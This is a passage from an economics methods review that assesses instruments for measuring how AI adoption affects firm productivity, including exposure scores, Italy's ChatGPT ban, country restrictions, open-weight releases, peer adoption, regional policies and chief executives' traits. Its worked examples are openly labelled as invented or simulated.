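The researchers' other evidence supports the direction of the estimate more than its size. In a separate panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, they compared each firm's results in 2012 and 2017. With employment and capital held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with about 2% lower value added. This comparison removes permanent differences between firms but does not account for a decline that led a firm to try AI. They expect the 2% figure to understate the loss, because errors in measuring AI use bias it towards zero and firms had up to five years to recover.

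The instrumental-variable estimates also suggest that the losses fell on older plants. The estimated effect on log total factor productivity was 0.08 (standard error 0.25) for plants under 25 years old and 1.13 lower for older plants. Older plants have more established routines for AI to disrupt, but they may also differ more in their finances, and the instrument cannot separate disruption by AI from existing difficulty paying for new equipment.

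### Skills as an instrument for language models

Firms can now use AI without hiring anyone to build it, so adoption depends less on AI specialists. In a Census Bureau survey cited by Hampole and colleagues, firms accounting for only 3.6% of employment named the lack of a skilled workforce as a barrier, while firms accounting for 8.8% said they did not know enough about what AI could do. An instrument based on the supply of machine-learning graduates would probably have a small first stage for chatbot subscriptions, but it could still be useful for studying firms that develop their own systems.

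The Danish study found that the presence of graduates in subjects outside science and engineering predicted the use of generative AI. An instrument based on the supply of graduates in general might therefore have a stronger first stage, but it would be much harder to defend because educated workers raise a firm's productivity in many other ways. A short course on using language models would come closer to the original idea, as long as firms got places for reasons unrelated to their prospects and the course taught little else.

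## Differences in access to language models as instruments

An instrument for the use of language models has to change how easily firms can get them. The release of a new model is hard to use as an instrument because every firm gets access on the same day, even though ordinary firms have no say in the timing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, almost any American firm could use it, so there were no similar firms without access to serve as a comparison. A change in average performance in 2023 could have come from ChatGPT or from anything else that happened that year.

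*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, treats the release as an outside shock. It counts a bank as treated if its regulatory filings mention generative AI after the start of 2023, and uses banks that never mention it as the comparison group. Although the banks did not control the release date, they chose whether to take up generative AI and write about it, so the study compares self-selected groups, much as OLS does.

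For access to a language model to be a valid instrument, the reason some firms could use the model and others could not must be unrelated to their performance. Within a company, managers can create a difference in access by giving the model to some staff and not others, as in the Alibaba experiment in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), but researchers comparing companies have to find a difference that already exists.

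### Ranking firms by how much of their work a model can do

Every firm could use ChatGPT, but a firm of bookkeepers had more use for it than a firm of roofers. Exposure designs rank firms by this difference. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, sets out a version that ends in a Wald ratio:

1. Give each occupation a published score for how much of its work a language model can do, and average the scores over the firm's payroll in 2019–2021. A firm that pays 70% of its wages to bookkeepers with a score of 0.6 and 30% to drivers with a score of 0.1 has an exposure of 0.45.
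2. Sort firms into five groups by exposure.
3. Compare how much labour productivity changed in each group between 2019–2022 and 2023–2025, within industries.
4. Divide the difference in productivity change between neighbouring groups by the difference in their adoption rates.

Agyekum tried the method on 20,000 simulated firms before a planned application to Canadian government records. The results below show how the method behaves and are not evidence about AI's actual effect.

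| Exposure group | Adoption rate | Change in log productivity, relative to the lowest group | Ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 31.7% | 0 | | |
| Second | 49.2% | 0.0135 | 0.077 | 0.032 |
| Third | 61.6% | 0.0171 | 0.029 | 0.090 |
| Fourth | 70.5% | 0.0266 | 0.107 | 0.607 |
| Highest | 77.0% | 0.0247 | −0.029 | 0.635 |

The first ratio is 0.0135 / (0.492 − 0.317) = 0.077, close to the average gain of about 0.08 that adopters received in the simulation. The ratios for the top groups are useless because adoption barely differs between them, which makes the first stage weak. Agyekum recommends using three groups instead of five and reporting the ratio only where adoption clearly rises with exposure.

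Agyekum also warns that the exclusion restriction is a strong assumption. Firms with many office workers may have gained or lost after 2022 for other reasons, such as changes in demand for digital services after the pandemic. A direct effect of exposure of 0.005 would add 0.029 to the ratio between the two lowest groups and 0.077 to the ratio between the two highest. In the simulation, exposure affects productivity growth only through AI use, so the accuracy of the first ratio is not evidence that the restriction would hold in real data.

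Exposure also leads existing users to use AI more, which creates the bias that Jones derived for always-takers. The comparison of the two lowest groups has 1.8 always-takers per complier, and the comparison of the two highest has almost 11. If the additional use raised each always-taker's log productivity by 0.01, the estimate from the two lowest groups would be too high by 0.018 and the estimate from the two highest by 0.108.

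Unlike the robot instrument based on replaceable jobs, exposure varies between firms in the same industry, so researchers can control for industry. They can also check whether exposed firms were already growing faster, but this check can produce false positives. When Agyekum clustered standard errors by industry, with about 40 industries, one common test in 20% of simulations found earlier differences that did not exist, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

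Local AI skills can be used instead of job exposure. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared small areas of China before and after ChatGPT's release and found that more new firms appeared afterwards in areas that already had more people with AI skills. The whole increase came from small firms. They counted new firms, so the result does not show whether existing firms performed better.

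### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Bans create sharper differences in access. On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy after the country's data protection authority found that it broke privacy law. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. The regulator gave no warning and acted on privacy grounds, so the timing had little to do with how Italian firms were doing. The ban is an instrument with a negative first stage, and its compliers are the users who stopped because of it.

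Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of listed Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do against those of less exposed Italian firms. They used similar firms elsewhere in Europe to remove wider trends. The exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value relative to the others during Italy's ChatGPT ban, and the effect was larger for small and young companies. The researchers found no similar gap after Moody's lowered its outlook on Italy's debt to negative in August 2022, which suggests that exposed firms were not simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy.

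The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9% is a gap between two groups of firms. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban may even have helped large listed companies by holding back smaller rivals that used ChatGPT to compete with them.

Share prices reflect expected earnings in all future years, so the 9% does not measure lost output. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would lower its value by 1 / (12 × 15), or about 0.6%. Four weeks without a chatbot cannot plausibly cost more than that, yet the estimated fall is 16 times as large. Investors probably feared longer restrictions. Prices of exposed firms did not recover in the two months after access returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about privacy rules had damaged confidence in these firms' long-run prospects. If so, the ban affected share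 prices through expected regulation as well as lost use of ChatGPT, which violates the exclusion restriction.

Two studies of software developers measured output instead, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, and disagreed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the first four after it. They found no significant overall change. The estimated effect on the chance that a user recorded any output on a given day was +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.9 to +2.1), from an average of 23%. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to record output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users were less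 likely to close reported problems. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT, which in 2023 was far weaker than current models, gave beginners code with errors they could not spot.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing access cut an index of coding activity by 6.4%, and beginners lost the most, the opposite of the earlier finding. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effect, because developers design, write and test software in cycles. A longer window is more relevant to firms, but it leaves more time for other events in Italy to affect the comparison.

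Neither study measures how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether users evaded the ban or switched to other models, and concluded that neither was likely to have changed their results much.

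When developers evade a ban on ChatGPT, the first stage is smaller. Suppose 30% of developers used ChatGPT before the ban, two-thirds of them kept using it through a VPN, and those who stopped lost 0.10 in log output. The reduced form is then −0.10 × 0.10 = −0.01. Dividing by the actual first stage of −0.10 gives the true effect of 0.10, but a researcher who assumes that everyone obeyed the ban divides by −0.30 and gets 0.033. If the time spent setting up a VPN also lowered each evader's log output by 0.01, the estimate of 0.10 would rise to 0.12.

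Listed companies probably evaded the ban less than independent developers did, because many of them restrict what staff can install on company networks. The first stage may therefore be larger for listed companies, whose performance economists most want to study, but nobody has published the data on their use of language models that would confirm this.

### Countries where a model is officially unavailable

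OpenAI's published list of supported countries excludes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, Quispe and Grijalba (2024) used GitHub totals up to the first quarter of 2023 to compare 120 countries that had access to ChatGPT at launch with 27 that did not. They used three methods. Difference-in-differences compares the average changes in the two groups. Synthetic control compares the supported countries with a mix of unsupported ones, weighted to follow a similar path before the launch. The third method combines the other two.

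| Estimated effect per 100,000 people | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899 | +595 | +646 |
| Software projects | 1,098 | +1,657 | +465 | +205 |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579 | +14 | +52 |

The first method implies that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developer accounts within four months, which is not credible. Supported countries include most of the rich ones, where the number of developers was probably already growing by larger amounts. With a better-matched comparison, only the effect on code uploads remained statistically significant, and only with the combined method. That effect is still a reduced-form estimate, because the study does not measure how many people used ChatGPT.

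When researchers measured use, the first stage had the wrong sign. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise the word choices of early ChatGPT, such as "delve", in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not allow it. The gap opened before China's first major legal chatbot reached the general public. The restriction may still have discouraged some people, but scientists in these countries, who were mostly Chinese, had a greater need for help with English. When Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still higher in the restricted ones.

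These results cover scientists, and firms may obey restrictions more closely than scientists do. But using a Wald ratio requires the restriction to be the main reason use differs between countries, and here demand was more important. The excluded countries also differ from the rest in ways that affect firms directly. Russia, for instance, was at war and under sanctions.

OpenAI tightened the restriction on 9 July 2024, when it began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Until then, Chinese developers had reached the service through proxy servers, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A researcher could compare Chinese firms that had built products on OpenAI's models with Chinese firms that had built on domestic ones, before and after the cut-off.

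No published study of firm performance appears to do this. One difficulty is that firms had little reason to disclose that they were getting round a restriction, and another is that they could switch to a Chinese model. Developers interviewed for *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), a report in the state-run Global Times, expected little effect on the domestic industry. If most firms switched within weeks, the first stage for AI use would be close to zero, while the cost of switching would still lower their performance.

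Other evidence suggests that restrictions change which models people use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines GitHub projects related to language models around major US policy events, including limits on chip exports. The number of copies made of each project per week rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that the odds of using a model with downloadable parameters were 2.23 times as high for papers with an author at a Chinese institution. An instrument based on such restrictions would mostly compare one kind of AI with another.

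### Open-weight releases and the firms that could not use AI before

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own hardware. Releasing such a model gives every firm access to it, but it is more useful to firms that could not previously use a closed model such as ChatGPT. Four reasons for this difference could serve as the basis for an instrument.

The simplest difference in access is whether a firm owns suitable hardware. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) cites estimates that running a compressed version of the full R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek takes $100,000 to $120,000 of graphics processors, and that the smaller versions take much less. Firms that already had servers could start more cheaply. But servers also help with data analysis and simulation, and firms that own them tend to be large. Firm fixed effects would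 remove only the part of this advantage that stays constant over time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services, which gave firms without servers access too and so reduced the effect of server ownership on adoption (the first stage).

Confidentiality is a more promising source of instruments. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices after employees uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. A model that runs on a firm's own machines removes the reason for such a ban. An employer's ban makes a poor instrument, because managers chose it and cautious managers may run the rest of the business differently too. A law or customer contract that forbids a firm from sending data outside is a better instrument. Since laws often cover whole industries, such as banking or health care, the comparison should be between firms in the same industry that do and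 don't handle the protected data.

Models also differ in the languages they handle well. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2025) uses the October 2021 launch of GitHub Copilot, which supported the programming languages Python and Rust but not R or Haskell. Contributions to Python projects rose by 37% relative to R, and contributions to Rust projects by 54% relative to Haskell. The underlying model could also write R and Haskell, but GitHub left them out for commercial reasons, including whether it could sell corporate licences. This weakens the independence assumption, because languages with strong business demand may have been growing faster anyway. Human languages are hard to use as instruments because firms working in Finnish, or in Thai, mostly share a national economy, which also affects their performance.

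Finally, some firms are not allowed to use Chinese models. The VPN company Surfshark counts 14 government-ordered bans on ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek in 13 countries. A ban on DeepSeek that applied only to government contractors would give them less access than similar firms, but government contracts also affect sales directly. The first stage would also be small, since contractors could use an American open-weight model instead. Jin and colleagues also found that US patents almost never mention Chinese models, although researchers at US companies use them in published work, and attribute this partly to legal and procurement reviews. If firms also hide their use in surveys, the undercount would inflate the estimate.

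### What share prices show about DeepSeek's release

The main evidence on firms comes from stock markets. Zhao studied 3,474 US listed companies around 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best available reasoning model and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's model. Zhao classified 733 firms as exposed because generative AI was mentioned on their earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, and excluded AI developers and hardware makers.

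From 21 to 28 January, exposed firms earned abnormal returns (returns not explained by general market movements) about 1.2% higher than the others. The gap was larger for small and young firms, which may struggle to pay for AI, and for firms with more secrets to protect, such as those that spend heavily on research. Firms that had talked only about older kinds of AI gained nothing. The gap did not reverse over the following month.

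This measure of exposure is flawed as an instrument for adoption because about 90% of the exposed firms had already said they used generative AI. In the 2026 dissertation version of the study, Zhao defines the exposed group as firms that had adopted generative AI or planned to. At most about 10% of exposed firms could therefore become new adopters, while many unexposed firms still could. The release might even have raised adoption more among unexposed firms, which would make the first stage negative. The 1.2% is more likely to reflect cheaper or more private AI for firms that already used it than new adoption.

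Investors may also have been wrong. A rise of 1.2% could mean that they expected profits to be permanently 1.2% higher, or that they saw a 12% chance of a 10% rise. Zhao acknowledges that returns alone cannot rule out hype, so Zhao looked for signs of real use. Exposed firms were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar models on later earnings calls and to include DeepSeek in code they published. Zhao also asked 925 Chinese listed companies about DeepSeek, mostly in March 2025. In their replies, 23.2% said they had already deployed it and 31.6% said they planned to. These figures are evidence that firms adopted the model quickly, but not that it made them more productive.

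*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's response to R1 in January 2025 with its response to Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% both times. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% after R1, because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia lost 4.6%, while the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of a leading OpenAI model, so it did not make AI dramatically cheaper as R1 had. Taboga treats both sets of returns as descriptive because company earnings reports also moved prices on those days, as did the US–Iran war in 2026. Pooling open-weight releases into one instrument would combine very different shocks.

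### A design based on open-weight access

No published study appears to use access to open-weight models in a full two-stage estimate of firm performance. The most convincing design would combine two of the reasons above. A firm that must keep its data in-house and already owns suitable servers gains a lot from a good open-weight model. A firm with only one of these features gains less, because it either cannot run the model or could already use a closed one. The instrument is the interaction of the in-house data rule, the servers and the period after the release, much as in the comparison of connected areas by suitability for AI. The controls must let the separate effects of the rule and the servers change over time.

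The invented figures below show the change from the two years before a release to the two years after it.

| | Change in AI adoption | Change in log productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Data rule, own servers | +18 points | 0.030 |
| Data rule, no servers | +6 points | 0.012 |
| No rule, own servers | +14 points | 0.026 |
| No rule, no servers | +10 points | 0.018 |

Among firms with a data rule, those with servers have adoption 12 percentage points higher and productivity growth 0.018 higher than those without servers, a ratio of 0.15. Some of that extra growth comes from other uses of servers. Among firms without a data rule, the differences are 4 points and 0.008. Subtracting these leaves a first stage of 8 points and a reduced form of 0.010, so the estimate is 0.125.

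The design assumes that the other benefits of servers grew equally in firms with and without a data rule. They might not have, because firms that cannot send data outside must do all their sensitive computing on their own machines. A researcher could test this by repeating the calculation for years before usable open-weight models existed, when the combination of servers and a data rule should have had no effect. The design works best in the first years after a release, because the first stage would shrink if suppliers of closed models began installing them in customers' own systems.

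The data are hard to assemble. Commercial databases of firms' IT equipment could show who owned servers beforehand, and contracts or regulations could show who had to keep data in-house. Download counts, such as those in *The ATOM Report* (2026), help date when a family of models became popular, but they do not identify firms. Adoption is the hardest part to measure, because neither invoices nor the ChatGPT logs that Chatterji and colleagues used record the models that firms run themselves. A survey would have to ask directly about models run on the firm's own machines, as well as those it rents.

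The sample also has to be large. With 1,000 firms in each of the four groups, the first stage would have an F-statistic of about 15, above the traditional threshold of 10. But if changes in log productivity have a standard deviation of 0.30 across firms, the standard error of the reduced form would be 0.019, almost twice the effect of 0.010. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 14,400 firms in each group, or almost 58,000 in total. Only national tax or business registers cover that many firms, and researchers would need to link them to records of servers, data rules and AI use.

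## Other firms' adoption, regional policies and managers' traits as instruments

Similar firms tend to make similar choices, so a firm is more likely to use AI if most of its peers do. With any survey that records which firms use AI, a researcher can therefore try to use peers' adoption as an instrument for a firm's own, without relying on fibre routes, bans or server databases. A widely reported estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% in Europe comes from a design of this kind.

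### The 4% estimate for European firms

Aldasoro and colleagues used the European Investment Bank's survey, which covers about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States each year. They count a firm as an adopter if it uses big data analytics and AI in at least part of its business, so some adopters may make little use of what others would call AI.

They wanted a measure of exposure to AI that did not depend on European policy or on the unobserved qualities of each EU firm. They took it from American firms, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used European robots as an instrument for American ones. They built the measure in four steps:

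1. Sort all firms by sector and size class.
2. Within each group, combine four characteristics into a single score. These are investment per employee, whether the firm has issued bonds or shares, whether it has introduced a new product or process, and whether it formally tracks its results against targets.
3. Find the five US firms whose scores are closest to each EU firm's score.
4. Give the EU firm a status of 1 if at least three of those five use AI, and 0 otherwise.

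So a French furniture maker that uses no AI gets a status of 1 if three of its American matches use AI. Aldasoro and colleagues regressed performance on this matched status. The table compares the results with those for firms' actual adoption, with standard errors in parentheses. The controls are the previous year's growth in fixed assets, profitability, debt and total assets.

| Outcome | Actual adoption | US-matched status |
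|---|---|---|
| Log turnover per employee, no controls | 0.162 (0.011) | 0.156 (0.030) |
| Log turnover per employee, with controls | 0.028 (0.011) | 0.041 (0.019) |
| Log value added per employee, with controls | not reported | 0.034 (0.018) |
| Log employment, with controls | 0.079 (0.006) | −0.012 (0.010) |
| Log wage per employee, with controls | 0.069 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.011) |

The 4% estimate is the 0.041 in the second row. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 8%, so it is significant at the 5% level, although the published table marks it as significant at 1%. Aldasoro and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.028 to 0.041 as a sign that OLS understates the effect of AI, but 0.028 is well inside the interval.

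They also found larger gains in larger firms. The estimate was 0.079 for firms with at least 250 employees and 0.040 for those with 50 to 249, while the estimates for smaller firms were negative and not statistically different from zero. Firms that invested more in training, software and data also gained more. Because employment did not fall, they concluded that AI made workers more productive without replacing them.

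### Why 0.041 is not an instrumental-variable estimate

Aldasoro and colleagues don't estimate how much the matched status changes adoption. They use it in place of actual adoption, so every firm with a status of 1 counts as an adopter, whether or not it uses AI. The 0.041 is therefore a reduced form, and they would have to divide it by a first stage to get the effect of adopting AI. If 40% of EU firms with a status of 1 used AI and 30% of the others did, the first stage would be 0.10 and the estimated effect would be 0.41, or about 51% more turnover per employee.

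They report no first stage, but another of their regressions shows roughly how large it could be. Among EU firms in the same country, sector, year, size class and age group, AI use was 11.1 percentage points more common at firms that formally tracked results, 9.2 points more common at firms that had issued bonds or shares, and 5.8 points more common at innovators. Investment per employee mattered little. Two similar firms that differed in all three respects would therefore differ by about 26 points in their chance of using AI. Even with a first stage that large, the estimate would be 0.041 / 0.26 = 0.16, four times the published figure. The true first stage is probably much smaller, since few firms differ in all three respects.

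The exclusion restriction also fails, so dividing by the first stage would not fix the design. Each EU firm is assigned the AI status of American firms, but its own characteristics determine which American firms it is matched with. Within a sector and size class, two EU firms can get a different status only if they differ in investment, finance, innovation or tracking. Aldasoro and colleagues chose these characteristics because earlier research had linked them to both technology adoption and productivity. They are therefore natural controls but a poor source of variation for an instrument.

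The matching makes each EU firm resemble its American matches, shrinking the gap in investment intensity between the EU and American firms from 8.2% to 0.8%. But the regression compares EU firms that have a status of 1 with EU firms that have a status of 0, and the matching does not make those two groups alike. If formal tracking were 30 percentage points more common among firms with a status of 1, and raised log productivity by 0.10 independently of AI, it would account for 0.03 of the 0.041.

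The estimates without controls also suggest that the instrument is not close to random. A nearly random instrument should have little to do with a firm's profits or size, so adding controls should barely change its coefficient. The coefficient on the matched status instead falls from 0.156 to 0.041 when the researchers add controls, almost as steeply as the coefficient on actual adoption. Some of the fall may come from the smaller sample, since not every firm has full accounts.

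The paper's appendix does not solve the problem. Aldasoro and colleagues try other combinations of country, sector and year effects, which give estimates between 0.033 and 0.076, but they never add the four matching characteristics as controls. Their existing controls overlap with investment and finance but leave out tracking and innovation. Another appendix table uses innovation as the outcome. Firms with a matched status of 1 were 7.8 points more likely to have introduced something new to the firm, compared with 3.5 points for firms that actually used AI. The researchers present this as evidence that AI adopters innovate more, but innovation helps determine the matched status, so the link comes at least partly from how the status was assigned.

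Adding the missing controls would remove all variation in the instrument along with the bias, because two EU firms in the same sector and size class with the same four characteristics have the same score, the same American matches and the same status. The estimate of 0.041 measures how much more productive a firm is when it resembles American firms that use AI, and firms that resemble them could be more productive for many reasons besides AI.

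### Average adoption in an industry or region

A simpler design would ignore the four characteristics and use the share of other firms in a firm's industry or region that have adopted AI. This share is a poor instrument, even though it does not depend on the firm's own management. Whatever raises adoption across an industry or region usually affects performance too, and other firms' use of AI can itself help or harm the firm.

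Suppose that when 10% more of its peers use AI, a firm becomes 3 percentage points more likely to adopt it, and that adoption truly raises log productivity by 0.10. The reduced form should be 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003. These invented figures show what happens when peers' adoption comes with something else:

| What comes with the 10-point rise | Direct change in log productivity | Estimated effect of AI |
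|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.10 |
| A surge in demand for the whole industry | +0.006 | 0.30 |
| Rivals with AI win some of the firm's customers | −0.006 | −0.10 |
| The firm learns from its neighbours' use of AI | +0.003 | 0.20 |

Competition alone can make useful AI appear to hurt firm performance. Acharya and colleagues found that total factor productivity fell at US listed firms without AI products while it rose at adopters, which they describe as consistent with spillovers or competition.

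A researcher might try to remove the shared shocks by controlling for each industry in each year, but then the instrument adds nothing to OLS. Take an industry of five firms, three of which use AI. Each adopter has two adopters among its four peers, or 50%, while each non-adopter has three, or 75%. Inside the industry, the peer average differs between firms only because of what each firm itself chose. The adopters' productivity minus the non-adopters' is then the OLS estimate, and the Wald ratio is exactly the same number:

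(average of non-adopters − average of adopters) / (0 − 1) = average of adopters − average of non-adopters

The 25-point gap in the peer average appears in both the reduced form and the first stage, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Without the industry controls, the shared shocks would bias the estimate again.

Using the same industry in another country avoids this arithmetic, but Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that global shocks could still affect both EU and US firms. Their controls for each country, sector and year absorb shocks that hit a whole sector equally, but would miss one that helped large, innovative firms on both continents.

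### AI staff at the firms a company hires from

A firm can also learn from other firms by recruiting their staff. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tracked AI workers' moves between employers in 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they calculated the average share of AI staff at the firms it had hired AI workers from in the past five years, weighted by the number hired from each. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm with 2% AI staff and one from a firm with 0.4% would score 1.6%.

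Wang and colleagues treat this score as a direct cause of the company's performance. Holding the company's own AI workforce and other inputs constant, they found that a 10% higher score went with about 0.05% higher sales. If that is a spillover, other firms' AI raises performance through a channel other than the company's own adoption, and the score violates the exclusion restriction as an instrument for that adoption. The evidence is not conclusive, because a count of AI workers misses AI that a company buys, so the score could partly reflect the company's own unrecorded adoption.

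Their estimates also needed instruments, since better companies may recruit from more advanced ones. One instrument is the same score calculated for the firms that the workers left. Using it raised the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.008, with a standard error of 0.004. If the instrument is invalid, the most likely reason is that strong firms recruit from other strong firms, which do the same, and these firms may also have overlapping customers, locations and reputations.

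The other instrument is how strictly the states that the workers came from enforce non-compete agreements, which stop staff from moving to a rival. The estimate is 0.007 (standard error 0.002). Enforcement restricts salespeople and managers as well as AI specialists, so it can change a company's performance through its non-AI hiring. The company also chooses the states it recruits from. Excluding companies based in California, which bans these agreements, gives an estimate of 0.006, but the sample still includes companies elsewhere that hire from California.

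A more basic problem is that the enforcement score is zero in 86% of the yearly observations, because those companies had recruited no AI workers from other firms. Without source states they have no natural score, yet Wang and colleagues keep them in the regressions. Both instruments therefore partly separate companies that recruit AI workers from those that do not, which is close to the selection the instruments should remove. The regressions also control for industry and year but not for permanent differences between companies.

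### The instrument behind the 8.87% productivity gain

Acharya and colleagues also use an instrument, but the 8.87% gain in total factor productivity that they link to AI comes from a difference-in-differences comparison of adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. The accompanying event study shows no unusual trends before adoption, but it cannot rule out a change of management or strategy that both led a firm to adopt AI and raised its productivity.

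Their instrument is the one that Babina, Fedyk and colleagues built from firms' ties to universities with strong AI research. Acharya and colleagues apply it mainly to patents, using a method called a control function:

1. Predict each firm's chance of adopting AI from its university ties, with controls for industry, year and ties to the ten highest-ranked universities.
2. Calculate a residual for each firm, which is positive if the firm adopted and negative if it did not, and larger when its choice was a surprise.
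3. Add the residual as a control when regressing patents on adoption.

The residual stands for the unmeasured reasons a firm adopted AI, such as ambition. With the residual held constant, the remaining differences in adoption should come from the university ties. The method suits patent counts, which include many zeros and call for a non-linear model. But the residual is a non-linear function of the controls, so the results can depend on the assumed shape of the adoption model as well as on the instrument.

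University ties are harder to defend here than in the original study, because a company that recruits engineers from research universities will probably file more patents whether or not it installs machine-learning software. Acharya and colleagues control for ties to top-ten universities but, unlike Babina and colleagues, not for ties to universities strong in other areas of computer science. They also had to drop the firm fixed effects used in their main comparison, because each firm's ties have a single value that doesn't change over time. Their control function therefore compares levels of patenting between firms, whereas Babina and colleagues studied firms' growth, which removes permanent differences in size or inventiveness.

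The instrumented results for patents are still positive, and Acharya and colleagues report that their productivity results also hold when instrumented in the same way. This adds little support to the 8.87% estimate, because instrumenting replaces the assumption of parallel trends with a weaker design. Productivity also fell among non-adopters. If rivals' AI caused that fall, the 8.87% gap includes the non-adopters' losses and overstates what adopters gained. After allowing for those losses, Acharya and colleagues estimate that AI adoption contributed about 0.61% to national productivity in a typical year after adoption.

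### Counting regional AI policies

Government policy can shift adoption for reasons that individual firms do not control. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* uses the number of AI policies in force in a Chinese firm's province at the end of the previous year as its instrument. The researchers found 1,343 such policies between 2016 and 2022. They measure a listed firm's AI capability with an index that combines mentions of AI in its annual report, AI-related assets and the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. They also score each firm's "readiness" from 0 to 1 by how often the technical fields of its patents appear together with AI in patents generally.

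In the first stage, a one-unit increase in the policy measure, on which almost all firms score between 0 and 5, raised the capability index by 0.0206. The standard error of 0.0088 implies an F-statistic of about 5.5. The researchers report a different statistic of about 8.4, which is also below the traditional threshold of 10. Their standard errors allow for correlation between a firm's observations in different years, but not between firms in the same province, which all share the same policies, so the estimate is probably less precise than reported.

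For log revenue per employee, the second stage gives

effect of one unit of AI capability = −1.167 + 1.044 × readiness

The researchers emphasise the positive coefficient of 1.044, which means that AI does more for firms in fields that are ready for it. But readiness cannot exceed 1, so the estimated effect is negative for every firm, at −0.67 for average readiness and −0.12 for the maximum. At average readiness, a firm one standard deviation higher on the capability index would have about 34% lower revenue per employee. The corresponding OLS estimate is close to zero, and slightly positive at full readiness.

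The most likely violation of the exclusion restriction comes from the money attached to the policies. The researchers report that local governments offered cash subsidies and tax cuts to firms that adopted AI. A firm could spend this money on extra staff, which would lower its revenue per employee even if AI had no effect. The first-stage coefficient is only 0.0206, so if this lowered log revenue per employee by 0.01 for each unit of policy, the estimated effect of AI would move by −0.01 / 0.0206 = −0.49. The researchers defend the instrument with a test on firms without AI staff or assets, but those firms would not receive subsidies paid only to firms that adopt AI, so the test would not detect this problem. Provinces that promote AI may also launch other industrial programmes at the same time.

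Subsidies for AI also give firms a reason to mention it more often in their annual reports, which would raise the capability index even if adoption did not change. This would make the first stage too large and pull the estimate towards zero.

### The age and training of chief executives

Managers decide whether a firm adopts AI, so their traits can also predict adoption. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (Kikuchi, 2025) studied 547 Japanese firms between 2018 and 2023. Among chief executives under 45, 47% led firms that had adopted AI, compared with 12% of those over 65. Kikuchi used chief executives' age and gender as instruments for AI investment and estimated a coefficient of 0.024 (standard error 0.009) for log total factor productivity, compared with 0.016 for OLS. Adding technical education and experience in the technology industry left the estimate at 0.024.

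Kikuchi describes this as a 2.4% productivity gain from adopting AI, but 0.024 is the effect of a one-unit increase in the logarithm of one plus AI spending. Doubling a large AI budget would therefore raise productivity by about 1.7%. The effect of going from no AI spending to ¥100 million depends on the unit of account. It is 0.024 × 4.6 = 0.11 if Kikuchi measured spending in millions of yen, and 0.024 × 18.4 = 0.44 if in single yen.

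The productivity regressions include firm and year fixed effects. These absorb the age of chief executives who stay in the job, since they all age by one year each year, and their gender and education, which do not change. The instruments therefore add variation only when a firm replaces its chief executive, and the estimate depends on comparing firms before and after such a change.

The exclusion restriction is very hard to believe when the instruments are a chief executive's traits. A new, younger chief executive with an engineering degree may reorganise the firm, close weak product lines and replace other managers, any of which can change productivity without AI. Boards may also choose such a person because they have already decided on an overhaul. The different traits give similar estimates, but this is only weak reassurance because the traits all describe the same person and the estimates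 could share the same bias.

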